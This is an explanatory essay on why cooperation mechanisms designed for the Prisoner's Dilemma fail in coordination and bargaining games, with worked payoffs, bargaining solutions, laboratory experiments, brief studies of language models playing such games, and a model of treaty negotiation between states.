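# Why cooperation mechanisms built for the Prisoner's Dilemma fail in bargaining and coordination games

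## The games, and the two problems of cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Its best-known model of cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players both do well if they cooperate, but each does even better by cheating the other. Researchers know many ways to make cooperation stable in this game. The players can meet repeatedly and retaliate, build reputations, sign binding contracts, or hand the decision to computer programs that inspect each other. All of these methods work by removing the gain from cheating.

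Some failures to cooperate, though, have nothing to do with cheating. Two companies may both want a common technical standard, and be willing to keep to one, yet go years without it because each holds out for its own design. So a mechanism that stops cheating doesn't necessarily help players agree on what to do, even though contracts and reputations look like all-purpose tools.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios structured as simple games, with and without a mechanism such as a contract or an exchange of messages. Averaged over all the games, each of the five mechanisms raised the share of choices that gave the highest total payoff, by between 3 and 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and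 26% with messages, because a model that had read that the other side would swerve often drove straight on. The mechanisms were only paragraphs in a prompt, so the size of the effect may depend partly on their wording. Even so, driving straight is the best reply to someone who is sure to swerve, as the payoffs below show.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome, all things considered, so it already includes any concern for the other players.

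A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for one by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same time. They also describe an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, which players keep without courts or police because each wants to keep it if the others do. But the agreement enforces itself only once the players have reached it, and the definition doesn't explain how they reach it.

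An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. It is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An outcome can have either property without the other.

### Five games

Four of the games fit in one table. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Game | Actions A / B | Both A | First A, second B | First B, second A | Both B |
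|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate / defect | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | stag / hare | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | swerve / straight | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Bach / Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if the other defects. Defecting is better either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. A game like this, in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would, is a social dilemma. Holt and Roth trace the Prisoner's Dilemma to an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January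 1950 to show that Nash's new equilibrium concept would not always predict behaviour well. People in that experiment, and in a great many since, often managed to cooperate to some degree. The equilibrium did not predict this, but it does explain why their cooperation is hard to keep up.

The Stag Hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 if the other hunts hare, while a player who hunts hare gets 3 either way. McAdams (2008) uses these payoffs in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay for legal scholars. Each player wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Only the stag equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, and both players prefer it.

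In Chicken, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. If the other driver swerves, a player gets 5 for going straight and 3 for swerving. If the other driver goes straight, the player gets −5 for going straight and 1 for swerving. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. If both swerve, they get 3 each, which is Pareto-optimal but not an equilibrium, because either could gain 2 by going straight.

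In Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Going to Bach together is an equilibrium, and so is going to Stravinsky together. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but each player prefers a different one.

The fifth game is the demand game from Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Two players each claim a share of 10. If the claims add up to 10 or less, both get what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, because a player who raises their claim gets nothing and one who lowers it gets less. If claims must be whole numbers, there are eleven of these equilibria, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0, all Pareto-optimal. There is also a wasteful equilibrium in which both players claim 10 and get nothing, since neither can gain by lowering their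 claim alone.

### Equilibria in which players randomise

A strategy can also be a lottery over actions, called a mixed strategy. A player will randomise between two actions only if both give the same average payoff; otherwise the player would drop the worse one. So when both players randomise, each player's probabilities must make the other equally willing to take either action.

In Battle of the Sexes, let q be the probability that the second player goes to Bach. The first player then expects 3q from Bach and 2(1 − q) from Stravinsky, which are equal at q = 2/5. In the mixed equilibrium, the second player therefore chooses Stravinsky, their favourite, with probability 3/5, and by the same reasoning the first player chooses Bach with probability 3/5. They meet at Bach with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and at Stravinsky with the same probability, so they meet 48% of the time. Each earns 3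 × 2/5 = 1.2 on average. If one player gave in and they always met at the other's favourite concert, the player who gave in would earn 2.

In Chicken, if the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving gives an expected payoff of 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, and going straight gives 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5. The two are equal at q = 3/4, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight a quarter of the time and they crash one time in sixteen. The average payoff is 2.5, which is less than the 3 each would get if both swerved, but well above the 1 that a driver gets by always yielding to one who never does. A driver who expects always to be the one yielding therefore has reason to prefer the mixed equilibrium, despite the risk of a crash.

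The demand game also has mixed equilibria. In one of them, each player claims 4 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3. A claim of 4 always succeeds and a claim of 6 succeeds two times in three, so either claim earns 4 on average, compared with 5 from an even split. One time in nine, both players claim 6 and fail to agree. Four times in nine, both claim 4 and leave 2 units unclaimed.

In the Stag Hunt, if the other player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so hunting stag is better only if p is above 3/4. A player who is 70% sure that the other will hunt stag should therefore hunt hare. There is also a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 3.

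John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the best-known theory of how players choose among equilibria, named the two attractions here. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than any other equilibrium. It is risk-dominant if it is the safer one when players are unsure of each other. In a game with two players and two actions, the test multiplies what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each player would lose 4 − 3 = 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium, so its product is 1. Each would lose 3 − 0 = 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so its product is 9, and hunting hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the better one against an opponent who is equally likely to do either, since hare then yields 3 and stag yields an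 average of 2.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance do not always determine which equilibrium players choose. In *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, Carlsson and van Damme (1991) compared several competing theories of equilibrium selection for stag hunts with any number of players. The players' interests align in these games, and the risky strategy pays more as more players choose it. People do not reliably follow the two criteria even when they agree. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports on a coordination experiment in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half of the subjects chose the strategy that belonged to it.

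### Enforcement and selection

The enforcement problem is keeping players at an outcome that each is tempted to leave. The selection problem is getting players to settle on the same equilibrium when there are several.

| Game | Enforcement problem | Selection problem | Players disagree about which equilibrium is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no | no, there is only one |
| Stag Hunt | no | yes | no |
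| Chicken | yes, if both are to swerve | yes | yes |
| Battle of the Sexes | no | yes | yes |
| Demand game | no | yes | yes |

A coordination game has several equilibria, and players lose if they aim at different ones. Every game in the table except the Prisoner's Dilemma fits this definition. A bargaining problem has several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently, which also excludes the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, whether players need enforcement depends on the outcome they want. They need someone to enforce the even outcome, in which both swerve, but if they are content for one of them to yield, they only need to settle who.

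McAdams distinguishes the games by a player's motives. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player wants to defect whatever the others do, while in a Stag Hunt, he wants to defect only if they do too. His example is a bank run, which law articles have repeatedly called a Prisoner's Dilemma. Withdrawing money is a nuisance, so a depositor has reason to do it only if he expects others to run. This makes a bank run a Stag Hunt with two equilibria, calm and panic, and depositors need assurance about each other more than they need penalties. Familiarity partly explains the confusion. When McAdams searched a database of law journals in August 2008, he found 3,051 documents that mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma and 243 that mentioned any of Stag Hunt, Chicken or Battle of the Sexes.

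Penalties can solve one of the two problems without solving the other. Suppose a court fines anyone who defects against a cooperator 3 units. The lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma now gets 2 instead of 5, which removes the temptation to defect, since a player facing a cooperator does better to cooperate. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator still gets 0 while joint defectors get 1 each. The fine has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. (Repeated play has a similar effect, since by the folk theorem it makes cooperation an equilibrium along with a great many other outcomes.) A stricter court could eliminate the mutual-defection equilibrium by fining every defection, including joint defection. Defecting against a defector would then yield −2, and cooperation would be best whatever the other player did.

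In Battle of the Sexes, a fine for abandoning the agreed concert is useless, since neither player wants to abandon it. A fine for going to Stravinsky would work very well, but only because whoever wrote it had already picked Bach. The court's power to punish doesn't help the players choose, because players who could agree on which concert to penalise could also agree on which one to attend.

### How far symmetry helps

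*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a two-player game as symmetric if, whenever the players can reach the payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). All five games above are symmetric. Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium that treats the players alike, which gives them a focal point, a natural outcome to aim for. In the demand game, this is 5 each, which most people would guess without communicating.

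In Battle of the Sexes, though, the equilibrium that treats the players alike is the mixed one, which gives each an expected payoff of 1.2. Two players who reason that they are in the same position and should therefore act the same way end up in the worst of the three equilibria. They do much better if they both see the same coin toss and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Each then expects 2.5, and neither wants to deviate once the coin has landed, so the plan is a correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, a coin toss that decides who yields gives each driver an expected payoff of (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as if both swerved, and the plan needs no outside enforcement.

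Stastny and colleagues explain the appeal of the coin through welfare functions, rules that score outcomes for the group, such as by the sum of payoffs or the payoff of the worse-off player. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' names doesn't change the score. In symmetric bargaining problems, every impartial welfare function recommends a fair coin if one is available. The scenarios of Cobben and colleagues are all symmetric, and the sum, the minimum and the product of the payoffs are highest for the same outcomes in 90% of them. The exceptions are all in Chicken, where outcomes often tie on the sum, as they do with the payoffs above (3 + 3 = 5 + 1).

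But without a coin, the rules can agree without helping the players choose between outcomes. In Battle of the Sexes, both matches have a sum of 5, a minimum of 2 and a product of 6, so each rule ranks them equally.

### Four solutions to the bargaining problem

Economists have looked for a rule that would pick one agreement in any bargaining problem, symmetric or not. The modern work starts with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which describes two people with a chance to "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". Nash assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. The disagreement point, (d₁, d₂), is what each gets if they reach no agreement.

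Nash set out four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. No other available agreement should be better for both players. If the problem looks the same from both sides, the players should gain equally. Removing options the players would not have chosen should not change their choice (independence of irrelevant alternatives). The units used to measure each player's payoffs should not affect the choice either. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point.

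The proof starts by choosing units that put disagreement at (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product of gains at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So all the agreements fit inside a big square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line where payoffs sum to 2. If everything in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would single out (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is still the solution when the unavailable points are removed.

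In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Under the product rule, Bill gives up, among other things, a ball that is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. Giving up the ball lowers Bill's gain from 14 to 12 and raises Jack's from 4 to 5, so their total gain falls from 18 to 17 but the product of their gains rises from 56 to 60.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. They dropped independence of irrelevant alternatives and took each player's best possible result into account. Under their rule, each player's gain is proportional to the largest gain that player could have got. The usual list also includes two simpler rules, the egalitarian solution, which makes the smaller gain as large as possible, and the utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the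 gains.

The rules select different agreements in an asymmetric Battle of the Sexes that Stastny and colleagues use. The payoffs are (4, 1) if both players choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and (0, 0) if their choices differ. If a shared lottery sends both players to Bach with probability t and to Stravinsky otherwise, their expected payoffs are (2 + 2t, 2 − t). In the formulas, u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from the agreement, and m₁ and m₂ are the most each player could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement would.

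| Solution | Rule | Result in the asymmetric game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximise $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$ | fair coin: 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the Pareto-optimal point where $\frac{u_1-d_1}{u_2-d_2}=\frac{m_1-d_1}{m_2-d_2}$ | fair coin: 3, 1.5 |
| Egalitarian | maximise $\min(u_1-d_1,\;u_2-d_2)$ | Stravinsky: 2, 2 |
| Utilitarian | maximise $u_1+u_2$ | Bach: 4, 1 |

A reasonable principle supports each result. The first player does best under the utilitarian principle and worst under the egalitarian one, and the reverse is true for the second player, so choosing a principle is itself a bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such principles normative disagreement.

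Some of the disagreement depends on whether one person's payoffs can be compared with another's. Measuring the second player's payoffs in units half the size turns the same game into an ordinary symmetric Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs (4, 2) and (2, 4). The egalitarian rule now recommends the coin flip, and the utilitarian rule is indifferent. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky results do not change, because neither depends on the units. Someone who thinks comparisons between people's payoffs are meaningless can therefore dismiss the egalitarian and utilitarian results, which are half of the table. Rescaling makes this game symmetric only because 4 × 1 equals 2 × 2, and in general it would not make the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide.

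The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ when two players divide 10 and the second may receive at most 5. The Nash solution is still 5 each, because the cap removes only agreements that the players would not have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the sum in proportion to the most each player could have received, which is 10 for the first and 5 for the second, so they get about 6.67 and 3.33. Sensible people disagree about whether the cap should reduce the second player's share from 5 to 3.33 when it still allows an even split.

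Impartial welfare functions can still rule out some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues imagine a more lopsided game with equilibria at (15, 10) and (1, 11). No impartial welfare function prefers the second, because it has a lower total, greater inequality and a poorer worst-off player. It is still an equilibrium, because if the first player is convinced that the other will insist on it, taking 1 is better than taking nothing.

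## Tit-for-tat outside the Prisoner's Dilemma

People who expect to meet again can reward each other for cooperating and punish each other for cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this reciprocity can make cooperation stable without a court or a contract. It is much less effective in Battle of the Sexes and Chicken, where two players can keep retaliating without ever settling on an equilibrium.

### Reciprocity in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

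Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, and each sees the other's past moves. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures their patience. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much to them as the same payoff now. The discount factor can also represent the probability of another round.

A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Two such players get 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If one of them defects, that player gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

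$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. The defection gains 2 now and loses 3 a round later, so it leaves the player no better off if δ is at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat requires more patience than grim trigger because its punishment lasts only one round.

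Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat won. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005), a review for biologists, gives the usual explanation: a tit-for-tat player never defects first, retaliates when the other defects, and forgives when the other returns to cooperation. Its main weakness is noise, since one mistaken defection can set off a long series of reprisals. A more generous version, which retaliates only two times in three, handles noise better, as does a strategy called Pavlov, in which a player repeats a move that earned a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

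### Retaliation in Battle of the Sexes and Chicken

In Battle of the Sexes, neither concert is "cooperate" or "defect", so it isn't obvious what a tit-for-tat player should copy. Suppose each player starts with their favourite concert and then copies the other's previous choice. The first player goes to Bach and the second to Stravinsky, and they swap concerts every round after that, so they never meet and always earn 0. The one-shot game's worst equilibrium, the mixed one, pays each player 1.2 on average.

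They could instead copy each other's stance (insisting on one's own favourite or giving way). But if both insist in the first round, both will insist in every later round, and they still never meet. Pavlov also fails, because both players get 0, switch, and get 0 again. Generosity with a random element would eventually break the pattern, but only because chance would lead one player to insist while the other gives way. In all of this, each player is punishing the other for failing to guess the same concert, even though neither has cheated.

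In Chicken, tit-for-tat at least has a natural meaning, with swerving as cooperation. But against someone who always goes straight, a tit-for-tat driver gets 1 in the first round and −5 in every round after that, while a driver who always swerves gets 1 every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing an unconditional defector gets 1 a round by retaliating and 0 by continuing to cooperate.

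Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but a crash is not an equilibrium of Chicken. A player who threatens to defect for ever will therefore want to carry out the threat once the other player expects it, whereas a driver who threatens to crash for ever will want to stop after the first crash, and the other driver knows this.

It can still be rational to resist for a while. With δ = 0.9, a driver would gain by enduring one or two crashes, but not three, if the other then swerved for good and both got 3 a round. But the other driver would also endure up to two crashes to keep getting 5 a round instead of 3. So each has a reason to hold out for as long as the other might.

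Patient drivers can sustain the outcome in which both swerve by using a different punishment. After one driver goes straight alone, the offender swerves in every later round while the victim goes straight. This outcome is a one-shot equilibrium, so neither wants to deviate from it. The offender gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, exactly as under grim trigger, so δ ≥ 1/2 is again enough. But both drivers must expect the same rule. An offender could easily conclude from the other's swerve that the other will keep yielding, and go straight again just as the victim does, so that the punishment begins with a crash.

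### Cooperators in clusters

According to Doebeli and Hauert, the mechanisms that rescue cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma all work by making cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Tit-for-tat does this through memory, but it can also happen without memory if individuals interact only with their neighbours and successful types spread to neighbouring sites.

In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli compared the effect of spatial structure in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game, in which a drift blocks the road between two drivers. Clearing it is worth b to each driver and takes labour worth c, which they share if both shovel. A driver gets b − c/2 if both shovel, b − c for shovelling alone, b if only the other shovels, and 0 if neither does. If c is less than b, these payoffs are in the same order as in Chicken, with shovelling corresponding to swerving. When individuals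 meet at random, evolution leads to a stable mixture in which a share 1 − c/(2b − c) of them shovel. If b = 3 and c = 2, half of them shovel.

EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online simulations, lets readers watch both games on a grid. Individuals play against their neighbours, and a neighbour with a higher payoff may take over their site. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators die out under random mixing but can survive on the grid in compact clusters, provided that cooperating requires a small enough sacrifice. In the snowdrift game, an individual does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so the clusters break up into thin filaments. Often fewer cooperators survive than under random mixing, and none survive if shovelling takes enough effort. The contrast between the games holds for square, triangular and hexagonal grids, although space helps cooperators in some versions of the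 snowdrift game.

The number of cooperators is an imperfect measure of success here. A pair's total payoff in the snowdrift game is 2b − c whether one driver shovels or both do, so losing cooperators lowers the total only if it leaves more pairs in which nobody shovels. A checkerboard of shovellers and idlers would have the same total payoff as a grid full of shovellers, but if cooperators die out, everyone gets 0. The mechanism also applies to people who choose their actions. Surrounding someone with cooperators gives them a reason to cooperate only if cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, which it isn't in Chicken.

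### How patience multiplies equilibria

Repetition creates many equilibria besides steady cooperation. The general result, called the folk theorem, applies to any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach through some pattern of play, as long as each player's average is higher than the lowest payoff the other could hold them down to. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those averages. The lowest payoff a player can be held to is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, and 1.2 in Battle of the Sexes.

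In the Prisoner's Dilemma, very impatient players can only defect in every round. Once δ reaches 1/4, they can also take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 each per round, because a player who refuses to be exploited in one round loses the 5 due in the next. Once δ reaches 1/2, they can cooperate in every round. More patience keeps all these possibilities and adds others that favor one player over the other.

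Suppose both players cooperate for two rounds, and player 1 defects in the third while player 2 still cooperates. They repeat this cycle forever, and any departure from it leads to permanent defection.

| Round of the cycle | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1 defects alone | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3.67 | 2 |

Player 2 has good reason to resent this arrangement but does better by keeping to it, because permanent defection yields only 1 per round. Player 2 is most tempted to defect in the round just before being exploited, when defecting would yield 5, but even then it is not worthwhile if δ is at least 0.75. The mirror image of the cycle, with averages of 2 and 3.67, is also an equilibrium. Both cycles and steady cooperation are Pareto-optimal, but the players rank the three differently. By the definition given earlier, the repeated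 Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a bargaining problem.

It rarely looks like one, because the payoffs are symmetric and cooperating in every round is the obvious way to treat the players alike. The selection problem becomes visible once the symmetry goes. If mutual cooperation paid 4 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, player 1 could argue for steady cooperation on the ground that it is simple and has the highest total. Player 2 could argue for a cycle in which player 2 defects alone every third round, which pays 2.67 and 3 and is much more equal. Patient players could sustain either one. Tit-for-tat would treat player 2's defection in the third round as cheating, but whether it is cheating depends on which agreement they have. (States that negotiate with a long future in view face a similar difficulty.)

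### Taking turns

Defenders of reciprocity can reasonably reply that it works at least in Battle of the Sexes, if the players have a convention of taking turns. A concert-goer who insists on their favourite out of turn has clearly broken the convention, and the other can retaliate. This arrangement is also fair and efficient, since on the payoffs above each player averages 2.5, the same as if they tossed a coin before every concert. Turn-taking can work even if the players know which round is the last, because the outcome of each round is an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

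In *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, Lau and Mui (2011) analyse a strategy that lets players take turns in Battle of the Sexes without communicating. In each round, both players randomise independently between insisting and giving way, until exactly one gives way. From then on, each copies the other's last move, so they alternate. If either departs from this pattern, they go back to randomising. Tit-for-tat can therefore support turn-taking in this game, but only after random choice has determined who gives way first.

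The strategy is an equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes however patient the players are, because a player who refuses to give way on their turn gets 0 instead of 2. Lau and Mui show the same for versions of Chicken in which the drivers' total payoff is higher when one swerves than when both do. With the Chicken payoffs above, the two totals are equal. Patience matters in games where insisting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

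On the Battle of the Sexes payoffs above, with δ = 0.9, their formula has each player insist with probability 0.53 in the opening phase. The first match takes about two rounds on average, and each player expects the equivalent of 2.27 a round. If the players instead kept going to whichever concert they first met at, winning the opening phase would be worth far more, and each would insist with probability 0.84. The first match would then take 3.7 rounds on average, and the expected payoff would drop to 1.96 a round, slightly less than the 2 that a player gets by always giving in to an opponent who always insists. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, prove more generally that players who start in identical positions and expect an unequal division later waste payoffs competing for the better part, and that this loss does not vanish as they become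 more patient.

### What people do in the laboratory

*Normative conflict and history dependence* cites experiments on one-shot Battle of the Sexes in which players often failed to coordinate, with mismatches in up to 60% of attempts. Repeating the game helps a good deal, but how much depends on the players' experience and information.

Kuzmics and colleagues paired 62 Caltech undergraduates anonymously for ten matches each. In every round, both players chose between a high and a low demand. If they chose differently, one got 30 points and the other got 10 (or 1, in one session). If they chose the same, both got nothing. A match either lasted 20 rounds or had a one-in-twelve chance of ending after each round. After a pair first coordinated by choosing different demands, it coordinated in 93% of later rounds, and 81% of pairs alternated perfectly from then on.

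Simple alternation is not the fairest pattern, because one player always gets the good turn first. In one session, the screen showed the gap between the two players' earnings, to encourage them to give the next good turn to whoever was behind. Even then, 74% of pairs alternated perfectly. Kuzmics and colleagues think people look for an efficient pattern and then choose the simplest one, which makes alternation a focal point for two players. Groups of three found this much harder. When they saw only their own payoffs, 3% of groups went straight into a regular rotation and kept to it, compared with 30% when they could also see what the others had chosen after the first success.

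Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, found less turn-taking. They deliberately recruited people with little experience of games that reward it, and each of their 20 pairs played a single match of 40 rounds. By the end, 40% of pairs were alternating, 30% had settled on one player's favourite, and 30% were doing neither. When Arifovic and Ledyard made the payoffs unequal and hid each player's payoffs from the other, only 5% of pairs (one of 20) alternated, and 65% settled on one player's favourite. Inequality alone doesn't explain the drop, because 40% of pairs still alternated when payoffs were unequal but both players could see them.

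The largest of these experiments, reported in Cason, Lau and Mui's *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (2012), used a game that combines the enforcement and selection problems. In each round, paired students chose between a good and a bad fishing spot. Two players who chose different spots each got the full value of their own, and two who chose the same spot split its value. The good spot was worth more than twice as much as the bad one, so choosing it always earned a player more in that round, and taking turns meant resisting that temptation. The 192 students, all in Hong Kong, each played seven matches, always with a new partner, and every round had a 90% chance of being followed by another round. Among matches of more than four rounds, 40% of pairs took turns when the spots were worth 98 and 42, and 19% did when they were worth 120 and 20.

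Turn-taking averaged 70 points a round in both versions, while both players crowding into the good spot yielded 49 in the first version and 60 in the second, more unequal one. Players therefore had less to gain from turn-taking in the second version. They also had to give up more to teach the convention, because taking the bad spot while the other player took the good one lost them 40 points, compared with 7 in the first version.

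The evidence on Chicken itself is more limited. Lau and Mui report that turn-taking was common in a 1997 experiment by Bornstein and colleagues, usually after some early failures to coordinate. Bornstein and colleagues called their game Chicken, but Lau and Mui classify it as a slightly different game, in which a player who gives way gets the same whether or not the other does too. Both giving way is therefore wasteful in that game, since one player could insist without leaving the other worse off. In Chicken, both giving way is an even compromise that leaves each player better off than yielding alone.

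### Where the convention comes from

These results support the defense of reciprocity, since pairs that find a convention usually keep it. In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, only 9 of 664 matches reached turn-taking and then lost it. But reciprocity doesn't explain how pairs find a convention, and more than half of the pairs in that experiment never found one.

People seem to start the game with some idea of taking turns. Arifovic and Ledyard simulated players who try out short plans and keep those that would have earned high payoffs. When neither player started with a plan to alternate, only 5% of simulated pairs learned to do so, compared with 40% of human pairs under the same payoffs. The figure rose to 91% when one player in each pair started with such a plan, but was only 61% when both did, because each planned to begin with their own preferred outcome and they kept failing to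 coordinate, as two tit-for-tat players do.

People also learn the convention from one another. In the milder version of the fishing game, 20% of pairs took turns when neither player had done so in an earlier match, compared with all 48 pairs in which both had. Some of this difference may be selection, since people who took turns early may have been more inclined to do so anyway. Typically, one player took the bad spot in the first round and the other returned the favour in the second. When only one player had experience, that player was the teacher in 69% of the cases Cason and colleagues could classify. Experience also caused a small problem, since both players went to the bad spot in over 16% of first rounds between two experienced players.

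An outside signal can also help. *Taking Turns in Continuous Time* (Zhao, 2021) studied Battle of the Sexes in continuous time, where players can change their action at any moment and have no natural rounds for taking turns. A regular signal with no effect on payoffs made both coordination and alternation much easier.

All of these sources depend on the players having something in common, whether a culture, a history of earlier games or a clock. A player without the right background can miss a convention that the other is already following. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 missed the pattern when it was paired with a partner that simply alternated. Players who know about turn-taking may still not want it. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes from the previous section, where the payoffs are 4 and 1 at Bach and 2 each at Stravinsky,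 alternating gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5. The second player would rather go to Stravinsky every time, and can defend this as the equal outcome. If the first player keeps going to Bach on "their turn", each will believe that the other deserves to be punished.

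## Treaty negotiation between states that expect a long future together

Two governments that expect to deal with each other for decades have a lot to lose by breaking a treaty, since each can keep punishing the other throughout that time. Political scientists in the 1980s used this argument to explain how states could cooperate without a world government. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted their argument about cheating but thought it left out the negotiation. Better terms are also worth more when a treaty will last for decades, so the long future that deters cheating gives both states a reason to hold out for them.

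### Prisoner's Dilemma or coordination

The optimists, known as cooperation theorists, included Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and Kenneth Oye. Their realist opponents thought that the most important problems between states resembled the Prisoner's Dilemma and that cooperation was therefore rare and fragile. The cooperation theorists largely agreed about the game but pointed out that states play it repeatedly. A state might leave its rival's spy satellites alone, for example, because the rival could shoot down its own in return. Cooperation theorists called the importance of later dealings the "shadow of the future", and Keohane argued that international institutions help by lengthening that shadow and making cheating easier to see.

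Other scholars thought that many international problems were about coordination. Arthur Stein and Duncan Snidal distinguished these problems from Prisoner's Dilemmas. Stein classed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the International Coffee Agreement as Prisoner's Dilemmas, and product standards and air traffic conventions as coordination games. In 1991, Stephen Krasner argued that problems like Battle of the Sexes were more common than Prisoner's Dilemmas.

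Fearon objected to treating a treaty problem as either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination game. Governments can write almost any treaty on arms, trade or pollution in many ways, and they will disagree about which is best, so they have to bargain over the terms before enforcing them. A few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, need hardly any enforcement, but almost all agreements need bargaining. Snidal had already suggested that repetition might make states care more about the exact terms, though he expected the arrangement's stability to matter more. Fearon built a model that includes both bargaining and enforcement to see how they affect each other.

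### Bargaining first, enforcement second

In the model, two states can adopt one of two deals, x or y, each a number between 0 and 1. Deal x is worth x a year to state 1 and 1 − x to state 2, and deal y is worth y and 1 − y. Since x is larger than y, state 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y. For instance, x could be a trade agreement in which state 2 lowers its barriers to a product made mainly in state 1, and y could be the same agreement without that concession.

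The first stage is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides take losses until one quits and gives up the prize. Until one state accepts the other's preferred deal, they lose c₁ and c₂ a year from not cooperating. In the second stage, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under grim trigger, so any cheating that a state detects ends cooperation for good. Both stages use the same yearly discount rate, r, which is lower for more patient states. A rate of 0.1 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9, and 0.01 to about 0.99.

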